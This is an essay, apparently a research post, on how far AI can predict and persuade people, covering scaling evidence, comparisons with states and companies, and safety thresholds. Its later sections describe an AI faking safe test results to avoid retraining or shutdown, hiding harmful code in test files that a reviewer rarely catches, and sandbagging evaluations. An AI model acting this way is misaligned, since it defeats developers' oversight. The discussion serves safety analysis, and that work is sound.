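The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued more generally, in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), that the things social scientists study lack the kind of predictability that scientific explanation requires. His *After Virtue* (3rd edition) identifies four sources of unpredictability: new ideas, choices people have not yet made, the game-like character of social life, and pure accident.

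*Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, recounts MacIntyre's example of a new idea, the wheel, which nobody could have predicted in detail without inventing it. This limits forecasts of technology and culture, though a forecaster that invents things faster than people do could partly escape the limit. It doesn't affect most of what insurers and retailers predict, because that involves no new ideas.

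The argument about undecided choices is weaker when someone else is making the prediction. A woman who hasn't made up her mind can't yet know what she will choose, but her friends may already know. An institution does have the same problem as the woman when its predictions about customers depend on decisions it hasn't made yet.

In a game, each side has reason to hide its plans. If someone plays rock-paper-scissors completely at random, no one can predict their next move correctly more than a third of the time. Rival governments and companies can make themselves harder to predict in similar ways, but a patient who gets a vaccination reminder has no reason to hide their plans from the pharmacy. Accidents are a harder obstacle to prediction, especially over long periods, as Bella's story shows.

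Two replies to MacIntyre's paper appeared the same year. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected the argument, which would rule out any social science. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of it but attributed the difficulty to people's interpretations of themselves, which are part of the events that scientists want to explain. On this view, old data may become a poor guide when people start to see themselves differently.

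*Comments on MacIntyre* (2013) points out that MacIntyre's account doesn't require events without causes, and compares it to Friedrich Hayek's view that society is too complex for scientific study. If complexity is the obstacle, how far human behaviour can be predicted depends partly on the forecaster's abilities, and a more capable AI could predict more of it.

MacIntyre also accepted that people keep to schedules and that their behaviour shows statistical regularities, and institutions rely on both. He thought managers largely pretend to have their expertise. The poor record of political professionals at predicting which messages work fits this view.

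### What a low ceiling would mean

The less predictable behaviour is, the less any predictor can outperform the others. Suppose a company's model explains 20% of the differences in profit between customers, and no possible model could explain more than 25%. Even a perfect AI could then explain only five percentage points more.

Those five points could still be valuable. If profits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £100, and the company selects the 10% of customers with the highest predictions, the better model raises the average profit by about £9 per selected customer (1.755 × (√0.25 − √0.20) × £100), or about £9 million across a million selected customers. Competition can make a small lead more important. An insurer with slightly better predictions can offer safe drivers a lower price and leave its rivals with more of the drivers whose risk they have underestimated.

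The limits on predicting individuals also matter less when predicting a group. If each of a million people independently has a 50% chance of voting, nobody can know who will vote, but turnout will probably be within 0.1 percentage points of 50% because chance variations between people mostly cancel out. The effects of events that affect everyone, such as a scandal or a recession, don't cancel out, so elections can still surprise forecasters.

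A plan that depends on one person can't rely on averages across many people. An AI that needed a particular official to approve something in three years' time couldn't rule out an illness, a new job or a change of government. It would do better to stay in contact with the official and adjust its plan as circumstances changed.

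## Whether limits on scaling will stop progress first

Even where people are predictable, AI may not become good enough to predict them. A shortage of computing power or text might hold back AI in general, or AI might keep improving at other tasks but not at predicting people.

### Chips, power, money and text

Most public estimates of these resources come from Epoch AI, a research group. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI finds that this number has grown for leading language models by about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run Epoch AI had identified, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

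Growth in AI chip production has slowed. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the market because they have taken a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

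*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 forecast by Epoch AI, identified electricity as the constraint most likely to limit scaling first. It still projected that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times as large as Grok 4's, would be possible by 2030. So far, builders have found the power they need. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

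Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that growth in computing power would slow because very large sites take years to build. One of its examples was Meta's Hyperion site, due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's newer projections are more optimistic, giving Hyperion the computing power of 3.7 million H100s (the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit) by January 2028. The largest site in July 2026 is projected to have 1.1 million. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site would double about every ten months, compared with every seven months since August 2024. The known plans therefore imply that growth will slow but not stop.

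Funding is harder to forecast than chip supply, because investors can change their minds much faster than a chip shortage can develop. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In June, investment by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow before the end of the year. One gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

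Public text may run out sooner than any of these. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the usable stock is about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and that developers will have used all of it between 2026 and 2032. New text is also becoming a less reliable record of people. AI may now produce more than half of new online content, according to an industry report cited in Data Stewards' *AI summer, data winter*.

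Developers can partly compensate by selecting and cleaning text more carefully. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

### The case for a slowdown

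The best argument for a slowdown is that the leading companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of all working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year, and a share of 20% reaches 84% after five years (20% × (4/3)⁵). From then on, they can grow only about as fast as total production. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

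Even so, Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop. If spending stayed constant, companies would still add chips each year, the chips would still improve, and researchers could train new models with the computing power they already had. This argument depends on how much developers can achieve through better algorithms.

Recent evidence suggests that algorithmic improvements can achieve a great deal. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than a fifth of Grok 4's total. As a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* points out,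 Kaplan's statement doesn't cover all the models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of better algorithms across the industry. They placed many tests on a single scale, so they could compare models that had never taken the same test, and then separated the gains due to software from those due to computing power. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, the training compute developers need to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

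Other methods produce very different figures. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for matching a capability that an earlier model had. Patel and Han's two factors multiply to about 44 over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But they left out everything developers do after the initial training on text, and their largest runs used a ten-millionth of the operations in a run of 10²⁶. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, where they help little. Sixfold a year is a reasonable middle estimate, but the range is wide.

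AI is also getting cheaper to use. The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Scoring 75% on a set of doctoral-level science questions cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the average rate held for simulated interviews, one that costs a dollar today would cost less than a cent in two years. More institutions could then afford digital twins, but the lower price wouldn't make them more accurate.

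A shortage of chips could still slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model:

software progress = constant × (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI assistants quadrupled research labour and the number of chips stayed the same, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). If the number of chips also quadrupled, progress would be four times as fast.

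Nobody outside the companies can check how well this describes them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, while Tadepalli puts the share below half. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

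AI progress shows no sign of a general stall so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of general ability has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A slowdown around the end of the decade is plausible, but a complete stop before then would require hardware and algorithms to stop improving at the same time, or someone to halt progress deliberately. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

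### How much accuracy more compute buys

The errors of AI models often fall along a curve of this form:

error = E + A × C^(−a)

Here *C* is effective compute. *E* is the error that no amount of compute can remove, such as error from chance events in people's lives. *A* sets the size of the removable error, and *a* determines how quickly that error shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose a is 0.1. Halving the removable error means halving C^(−0.1), so C has to rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year and nobody adds hardware, that increase takes just under four years (ln 1,024 / ln 6 = 3.9). The total error falls by less than half. For example, if a model's predictions are off by 12 points and E is 8, halving the rest reduces the error only to 10.

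The table shows how the time depends on hardware and on how far better algorithms help with predicting people, with a still at 0.1.

| Growth in training compute per year | Gain in efficiency per year | Years to halve the removable error |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 6-fold | 2.0 |
| 2.5-fold | 6-fold | 2.6 |
| None | 6-fold | 3.9 |
| None | 2-fold | 10 |

If hardware growth stopped, halving the removable error would take about twice as long as it does now. It would matter more if the efficiency gains did not carry over to predicting people. The sixfold estimate comes from tests of general ability, and an algorithm that makes a model six times as efficient at learning to program may improve its predictions of people much less.

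### Whether general progress carries over to people

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this. It combines 20 datasets on opinions, moral dilemmas, gambles and other choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. It tested how well 45 language models could predict what share of a group would give each answer. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than assuming every answer is equally popular scores 0. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, a prediction of 60% and 40% scores 50 because its error is half that of an even split.

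The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models generally did better. Within a model family, each tenfold increase in the number of parameters (adjustable values) added roughly the same number of points. The scaling formula produces nearly the same pattern over a limited range when a is small, so the results are compatible with the formula.

Two versions of Qwen2.5, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, scored 23.8 and 27.6. If training compute rose in proportion to size and E were zero, a would be about 0.064. Halving the error would then take about 50,000 times the effective compute, which would take about six years to reach if effective compute grew sixfold a year. Two models are too few to establish a curve, and a would be higher if E were above zero, but 0.1 is at least a plausible order of magnitude.

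Some kinds of general progress seem to help models simulate people more than others do. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning (0.94), but much less with scores in competition mathematics (0.48), though eight models are too few for a firm conclusion. Giving models more time to reason didn't help. Claude's score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, and the other models' scores barely changed or fell slightly. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes a model's simulated people deliberate too rationally, when real people often rely on rules of thumb.

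Much of the recent improvement in AI came from teaching models to reason and complete tasks, which is a serious problem for anyone who extrapolates from general progress. Developers first train a model to predict text, and its prediction error is called pretraining loss. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and actions. The gains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.6 and 3.7 came almost entirely from this later training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the three models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

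The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot has mixed effects on its predictions of people. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this training, which is close to the test of variance collapse proposed earlier. Where most people give the same answer, the training raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the training made predictions worse. On average, the models gained about 6.5 points from following instructions better and lost about 1.7 because their predictions became less varied. Even the best models did very badly on questions about conspiracy theories and manipulative personalities, often worse than simply predicting an even split among the answers, so they would be little help to a government worried about extremists.

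The newest models in Hu and colleagues' results date from spring 2025. If predicting text matters most for predicting people, today's newest models may be better at predicting people than those results suggest. Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, though results on capability tests have not sped up similarly. But more capable models did not reliably do better in Verasight's synthetic polls.

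The same distinction matters for attempts to slow AI down. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company set limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan was replying to this proposal, and one of his objections is that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If SimBench is a good guide, such a limit might slow progress at predicting people more than progress at programming, although it wasn't designed to do so.

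### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

Developers can also train a model directly on behaviour, as with Centaur. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) repeated this using the same 160 psychology experiments and 14 models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. They then tested the models on new participants in those experiments and on 18 experiments left out of training.

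In the familiar experiments, model size made little difference. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters typically gave a probability of 48% to the choice a person actually made. Training on behaviour raised this to 59%, compared with 60% for a model 23 times as large. When Oh and Gobet let the training adjust more of the small model, it matched their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters.

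In the unfamiliar experiments, larger models were clearly better. A tenfold increase in size multiplied the typical probability by about 1.11 (from 40% to 44%, for example), compared with 1.01 in the familiar experiments. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, though the largest model was still small by current standards. Training on behaviour helped less reliably than in the familiar experiments, and only three of the 14 trained models beat the best model without it.

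An institution that asks the same question about similar people every month, such as whether a customer will miss a payment, has little to gain from a larger model, so a shortage of chips would do it little harm. Larger models are more useful in situations with no record of similar cases, where institutions' usual methods are weakest.

Scale also has a modest effect on persuasion. In the large British experiments, persuasion rose by 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grew sixfold a year with no new hardware, the gain would be about 1.2 points a year (1.6 × log₁₀ 6). The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o was about three times that yearly gain, so changes in later training can matter more than size.

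### Fresh data about people

Mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check many answers within seconds. A developer whose test takes one minute can run about half a million rounds in a year, each building on the last. A campaign that measures whether a message still works a month later can complete only 12 rounds a year. It can test many messages in each round if it has enough people, but faster chips won't shorten the wait. To find out whether a model can predict who will have a child within three years, researchers have to wait three years or use old records.

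Old records also have limits. Oh and Gobet trained their largest model on a sixteenth of the data and then doubled the amount four times. Each doubling reduced the model's prediction penalty, −ln p, by less than the one before (0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008). If the gains kept shrinking at the same average rate, an unlimited supply of similar data would reduce the penalty by only about 0.03 more, roughly a sixth of what the models gained on average from being trained on behaviour at all. More participants in the same experiments would therefore help little. A developer would gain more from records of people in many different situations, which are harder to get.

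Privacy law makes personal data even harder to get. In the European Union, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and generally can't reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for. The law gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions, religion or health. A bank can still predict whether its own customers will repay, but the rules are a greater obstacle to an AI developer that wants to train a single model of human behaviour on combined bank, pharmacy and phone records. Developers can avoid this obstacle by paying volunteers for their data, but only on a much smaller scale.

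AI companies have one large source of data of their own in chatbot conversations, where people describe their plans, worries and reasons, often before acting on them. These conversations also show how people respond to advice and arguments. A company could randomly vary its chatbot's replies and compare what users say next, which would measure the effects of the replies rather than just correlations.

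Outsiders know little about how well these records predict anything. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announces a public tool for studying how people use ChatGPT, based on metadata from 8.3 million messages. Metadata can show patterns of use, but testing predictions would require the conversations themselves and a record of what the users did afterwards.

AI companies often lack that record as well. A user may ask about changing jobs and never mention it again. People who talk to chatbots also differ from those who don't, and major developers let at least some users keep their conversations out of training. But as assistants start to book flights and order shopping, the companies that run them will see the choice as well as the conversation before it. They would then have the kind of data that retailers and banks have now, along with people's own explanations, and Oh and Gobet's results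 suggest that even a small model could learn a lot from them.

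## Where to set the threshold for concern

States and companies are a natural yardstick for AI because they are the most powerful agents that already predict and steer people, and most of us live alongside them without disaster. An AI that understood people less well than they do would therefore seem to add little that society hasn't handled before. This inference depends on why institutions have been tolerable. If understanding people doesn't allow anyone to do much harm, an AI with the same ability should be tolerable too. But if institutions are tolerable because they consist of people and answer to courts and voters, the same ability could be much more dangerous in a machine.

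### Institutions as artificial agents

In *The Handover*, the Cambridge political scientist David Runciman (2023) argues that humanity already has centuries of experience with superhuman artificial agents, namely modern states, which date from the seventeenth century, and modern corporations, which came later. They can do things no person can, and they work more or less regardless of who staffs them. They are also easy to copy. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, but both became rich with the same kind of state. Runciman credits states and corporations with helping to reduce poverty and disease, and blames them for world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage. He thinks they could still destroy humanity, so he doesn't intend the comparison to reassure.

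According to a review quoted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, Runciman likens the state to a general AI, which serves many purposes, and the corporation to a narrow AI, which serves a few. People are free and safe only while states and corporations balance each other.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) uses corporations to test the argument that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The argument's three steps are that advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals, that most of those goals will be very bad for people, and that the systems will be able to take control. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that the steps still seem to work. Companies pursue profit, profit differs from human welfare, and a large company can do far more than any individual. Yet hardly anyone expects a company to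 end civilisation. She concludes that supporters of the argument must explain what makes AI different, because otherwise the same reasoning implies that companies will cause a catastrophe. They might say that companies consist of people who can restrain them, or that companies aren't clever or coherent enough to take over.

Grace also questions how much room there is to improve on what humans can already do. AI may not predict or manipulate people much better than institutions already do, and people may soon get better at resisting better advertisements. The poor predictions of life outcomes support the doubt about prediction. The persuasion experiments are less favourable to Grace, since AI changed more minds than world-champion debaters did, although people could still develop resistance.

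Someone who judged superhuman agents by the record of governments would also worry more about building another kind than someone who judged them by the record of companies. The largest governments are far more powerful than companies, and several have built nuclear arsenals that they have come close to using.

### What an AI would lack

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that companies are superhuman only at some tasks. A company can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because the work can be divided into parts. When the work can't be divided, the company does little better than its best employee. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could not have played the board game Go much better than its strongest player. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov even beat a team representing the rest of the world.

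Arbital accepts that companies can form realistic psychological models of people and try to deceive them. The differences it considers important lie elsewhere:

- **Speed.** With more staff a company can answer more letters, but nobody reads a letter any faster. Companies react slowly enough for courts and regulators, which are also slow, to keep up.
- **Copying.** A growing company has to recruit strangers and get them to work together. An AI could run more copies of itself whenever it had the computing power.
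- **Coordination.** Employees have interests of their own. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the employees who risked prison would receive only part of the benefit. Even the staff of a tobacco company would refuse to help kill everyone, themselves included.
- **Outside constraint.** A company has to deal with governments, competitors, customers and public opinion. All of them consist of people who think as fast as its managers do, and they can punish those managers personally.

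Arbital compares companies with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that is far more capable than any human and whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. An AI that merely matched a bank at predicting its customers would lack the maximiser's ambitious goal and brilliant strategies. But it would still be fast and easy to copy, with no employees who might object. Its copies might not cooperate as perfectly as Arbital predicts, since some of the simulated societies described earlier collapsed when their agents failed to cooperate.

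Chatbots could make mass manipulation easier to carry out and to hide, because they need far fewer employees. Suppose a ministry wanted to deceive a million citizens by talking to each of them individually. If each member of staff could hold 20 conversations a day, the ministry would need about 230 people for a year, and any of them could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. With a chatbot, it would need only a few people who could keep the secret.

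The record of institutions is therefore weak evidence about such an AI. The ability to model people might be fairly harmless no matter who has it, or it might be harmless only when human staff and legal checks restrain its owner. Under either hypothesis, society would probably survive its institutions. If the probability of survival is 95% under the first hypothesis and 90% under the second, survival multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would end up about 51% confident in the first.

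Grace fairly replies that an AI wouldn't start with an institution's advantages either. Much of a person's power comes from money, legal rights, allies and a position that makes others listen, and people may decide not to give these to AI. An AI that a company runs is also subject to the law through the company. So an AI that matched institutions at understanding people would lack some of their restraints but also much of their power.

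### Five possible thresholds

| Threshold | What would show that AI had crossed it | Cost of setting it too early | Cost of setting it too late | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a skilled persuader | A randomised contest with paid professionals | Limits on useful teaching and health advice | Fraudsters and fringe campaigns get expert persuaders | Crossed in text conversations |
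| Matching institutions at lower cost | Similar accuracy for the same people and outcomes, at a fraction of the price | Charities and small councils lose affordable research | The ability spreads in open models that nobody can recall | Crossed for some survey experiments, but not for opinion on new issues |
| Beating institutions' forecasts | Hundreds of sealed forecasts, scored against an institution's best method | Limits on forecasts that give nobody any influence | The leader may already be using its advantage in private | Not shown; polls and conventional models mostly win or tie |
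| Epistemic efficiency about people | Nobody can predict the direction of its errors, even with its full record | Effort spent on a distant problem | Serious manipulation happens long before the alarm | Far from crossed; many errors follow known patterns |
| Measured harm | Losses, changed votes or bad decisions that investigators can trace to AI | Blaming AI for harm with other causes | People have already suffered, perhaps permanently | Many cases of AI propaganda, but no measured effect on an election |

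AI has already matched skilled persuaders, at least when people agree to a text conversation. No obvious upheaval has followed, probably because persuaders also need an audience. The threshold is therefore a poor reason to stop developing AI, though it does justify starting to measure how many people talk to persuasive systems and who runs them.

The possibility that AI could match institutions' understanding of people at lower cost deserves more attention than it gets, because expense helps limit manipulation. Suppose a good test of ten messages costs $50,000. A political party can afford several, but a small gang of fraudsters can't afford any. If an AI could run a test almost as good for $50, the gang could run one every day. The party would gain much less, because it already had good tests.

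Anyone using this threshold has to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as a match. In the 2026 Senate races, the synthetic respondents' error was 1.9 points larger than the polls', so they would pass if the permitted gap were two points and fail if it were one. A two-point gap might be acceptable to a small council but too large for a party deciding where to spend its last million dollars.

It takes many forecasts to show that AI is better than an institution. Suppose AI gives the more accurate forecast 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a test needs about 780 independent questions:

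(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

An election cycle with 14 competitive races would never provide enough cases to test whether AI understands people better than institutions do. A bank could run the test on 780 loans in an afternoon, but it has little reason to publish the result. AI may therefore overtake institutions in commerce long before the public learns that it has done so in politics.

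A moving baseline makes the test even harder to pass. Grace points out that the relevant human competitor is a person with the latest tools, so AI may never count as beating institutions that keep adopting it. Fixing the baseline at a date before AI was widespread avoids this problem. It also measures how much better anyone can now predict ordinary people, which is the change they would notice.

Epistemic efficiency is the threshold most likely to raise concern too late. Arbital says that an AI that is efficient relative to all of human civilisation can use any tactic a human can think of and anticipate any tactic a human has thought of, but an AI could do either without being efficient. One commenter on the page objects that Arbital itself often places the hard safety problems in AI systems that aren't yet efficient, particularly at predicting human behaviour. I would add that no test could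 prove efficiency, because a test can only show that a particular group of people failed to find a pattern in the AI's errors.

### Acting before the ability appears

Alignment theory uses thresholds differently from most regulators. By the time an AI acquires one of the abilities on Arbital's list of advanced agent properties, its developers may need to have already solved the corresponding problem, so the list doesn't mark when society should start thinking about it.

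Modelling people is the clearest case, because an AI can use this ability to distort its own test results. An AI that can model its developers can predict which results they hope to see. If it also has a goal they would disapprove of, it has a reason to produce those results, since they might otherwise retrain it or switch it off. A good score could therefore come from a safe AI or from one that can predict how a safe AI would behave and imitates it.

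Arbital sets the threshold for concern surprisingly low. It treats the basic ability to model other agents as an absolute threshold, which doesn't depend on how well humans do it. An AI with that ability might already realise that its programmers could get in its way, and try to hide facts from them. Arbital separately lists realistic models of human psychology, which would allow an AI to manipulate people. Neither level requires the AI to understand people better than a state or a company does.

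An AI could also exploit a model of one person without persuading anyone. Suppose a reviewer checks code that an AI has written and misses 10% of harmful changes overall, but 40% of those hidden in test files. An AI that knows this one fact about the reviewer can hide its harmful changes in test files and get them through four times as often as if it placed them at random.

One response is to build what Arbital calls "behaviorist AI", a system deliberately made less able to model minds. This would be hard to do with language models, which learn from text about people and are useful partly because they understand what users mean.

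The more practical response is to set the alarm below the level that would be dangerous:

alarm level = dangerous level − (yearly progress × years needed to prepare) − margin for error

Suppose an effect of 25 points in a standard persuasion test would be dangerous, models gain four points a year, safeguards take 18 months to build, and the test may be off by three points. The threshold for concern should then be 16 points, which allows for six points of gain while the safeguards are built and three points of test error. But nobody has established how large an effect on persuasion would be dangerous, and there is no standard test for modelling people more generally.

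### What the official thresholds measure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained the most explicit scale for persuasion. It had four levels, depending on what kind of human persuasion a model could produce at almost no cost:

| Level | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an opinion piece from a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an average person |
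| High | A "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | Content that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests |

OpenAI promised to release only models rated medium or below after safeguards, and to continue developing only those rated high or below. Today's models are clearly more persuasive than an average person, but it is hard to say whether they would count as high, because the definition doesn't separate the quality of the content from the size of the audience. A national leader changes a country partly because millions of people are listening. A chatbot could be just as persuasive in each conversation without having that influence.

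The scale lasted 16 months, until OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced five criteria for the risks the company tracks: plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI continued to track biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, but moved persuasion to other policies, including limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion probably fits the last criterion worst, since opinions change slowly and can change back. It is harder to argue that persuasion can't be measured, given the experiments described earlier.

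According to Fortune (2025), safety experts were divided over the new framework, and some criticised it for removing persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society has to deal with much of the problem, but that this doesn't excuse OpenAI. His strongest evidence is OpenAI's own definition of the critical level, which describes a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. Such a model would be a severe danger on any reasonable criteria, however unlikely it seemed in 2025.

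The 2025 version was still in force on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks and needed stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring used about 20% more computing power. The computing power that such safeguards need is one reason companies don't want alarms to go off too early.

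Manipulation has returned in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". For all of these except manipulation, it has tiers describing what a model at each level could do. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that watching for misuse after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

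That is reasonable for influence campaigns, because their success depends on audiences that no laboratory test includes. But OpenAI can monitor only the people who use its own services, so it can't see campaigns that run an open model elsewhere. Monitoring users also can't reveal whether an unreleased model is manipulating OpenAI's staff.

Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls a "critical capability level". It introduced the level in Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and kept it in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches the level if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes situations, and if people could misuse this ability to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google would then have to show that its safeguards were adequate before releasing the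 model to the public. Only harm beyond what would happen in a world without generative AI counts, so the baseline doesn't rise as institutions adopt the technology.

Google hasn't put a number on "substantially", and it describes the level as exploratory. It has added a lower level that gives earlier warning for biological and similar weapons, but not for manipulation. However, it does set "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, for the same purpose as the alarm in the formula above. A company representative told Axios that its tests of manipulation include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

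The EU's AI Act mostly regulates how people use AI, however capable it is. It bans systems that distort people's behaviour through deceptive or manipulative techniques and are likely to cause significant harm, and systems that exploit weaknesses such as age or disability. The Act also regulates some prediction that involves no persuasion. It bans using only a person's profile or personality to predict that they will commit a crime, and it classes most credit scoring as high-risk. These rules can cover a very inaccurate credit model but may not cover a very accurate model of voters unless someone uses it to influence an election.

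The Act as adopted in 2024 also presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations could pose risks to society as a whole. Developers can show that they manage those risks by following a code of practice, which covers the same four dangers as OpenAI's governance framework. But the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to whether a model understands people. Chiron simulated experiments better than much larger models, although its total training was probably far below the Act's threshold.

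California's definition of catastrophe also fits manipulation poorly. The definition, which OpenAI's governance framework follows, includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. A swarm that cheated three million people out of $500 each would cost them $1.5 billion, but its operator could argue that these were three million separate incidents. An election decided by manipulated votes might not involve any deaths or property losses.

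None of these company thresholds tests a model's ability to predict people separately from its ability to persuade them. The nearest is Google's level for "stealth and situational awareness", which depends on whether a model understands its situation well enough to get around basic oversight. A more direct test would have the model predict its own reviewers' decisions, such as which of 200 code changes each will approve. If it predicted them better than the reviewers' colleagues could, the developer would know that its reviewers were no longer an independent check. The test would be inexpensive to run, although a model could hide the ability by deliberately doing badly.

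### Who has the ability

The right threshold also depends on who would use the ability, which the argument for concern usually leaves open. There are at least three cases.

In the first case, an institution uses AI to model its own citizens or customers. The AI can do harm without predicting better than existing methods. A police force that arrests people on the basis of bad predictions harms the people it wrongly picks out, and an insurer can treat people unfairly with a model no better than last year's. AI also replaces some of the employees who might have objected. The threshold for concern should be low here, and it should depend on how the AI is used: what the institution may predict, what it may do with the prediction, and whether people can challenge it. Existing law is most useful in this case because the AI has an owner who can be sued, fined or voted out.

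In the second case, an AI developer comes to understand people better than governments do, which data from its users' chatbot conversations could make possible. Beating institutions' forecasts is the natural threshold for concern here, because it would mark a shift of power from elected governments to a private company. That shift would upset the balance between state and corporation that Runciman considers necessary.

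The companies' own thresholds mainly address misuse by outsiders, so they are weakest against misuse by the companies themselves. Google says that background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with misuse by insiders. Such controls might stop a dishonest employee, but they wouldn't stop the company's leaders from deciding to influence an election. OpenAI's limits on political campaigning apply to people who use its products. Only someone outside the company can enforce a threshold against the company itself, and they would need access to its private forecasts and experiments.

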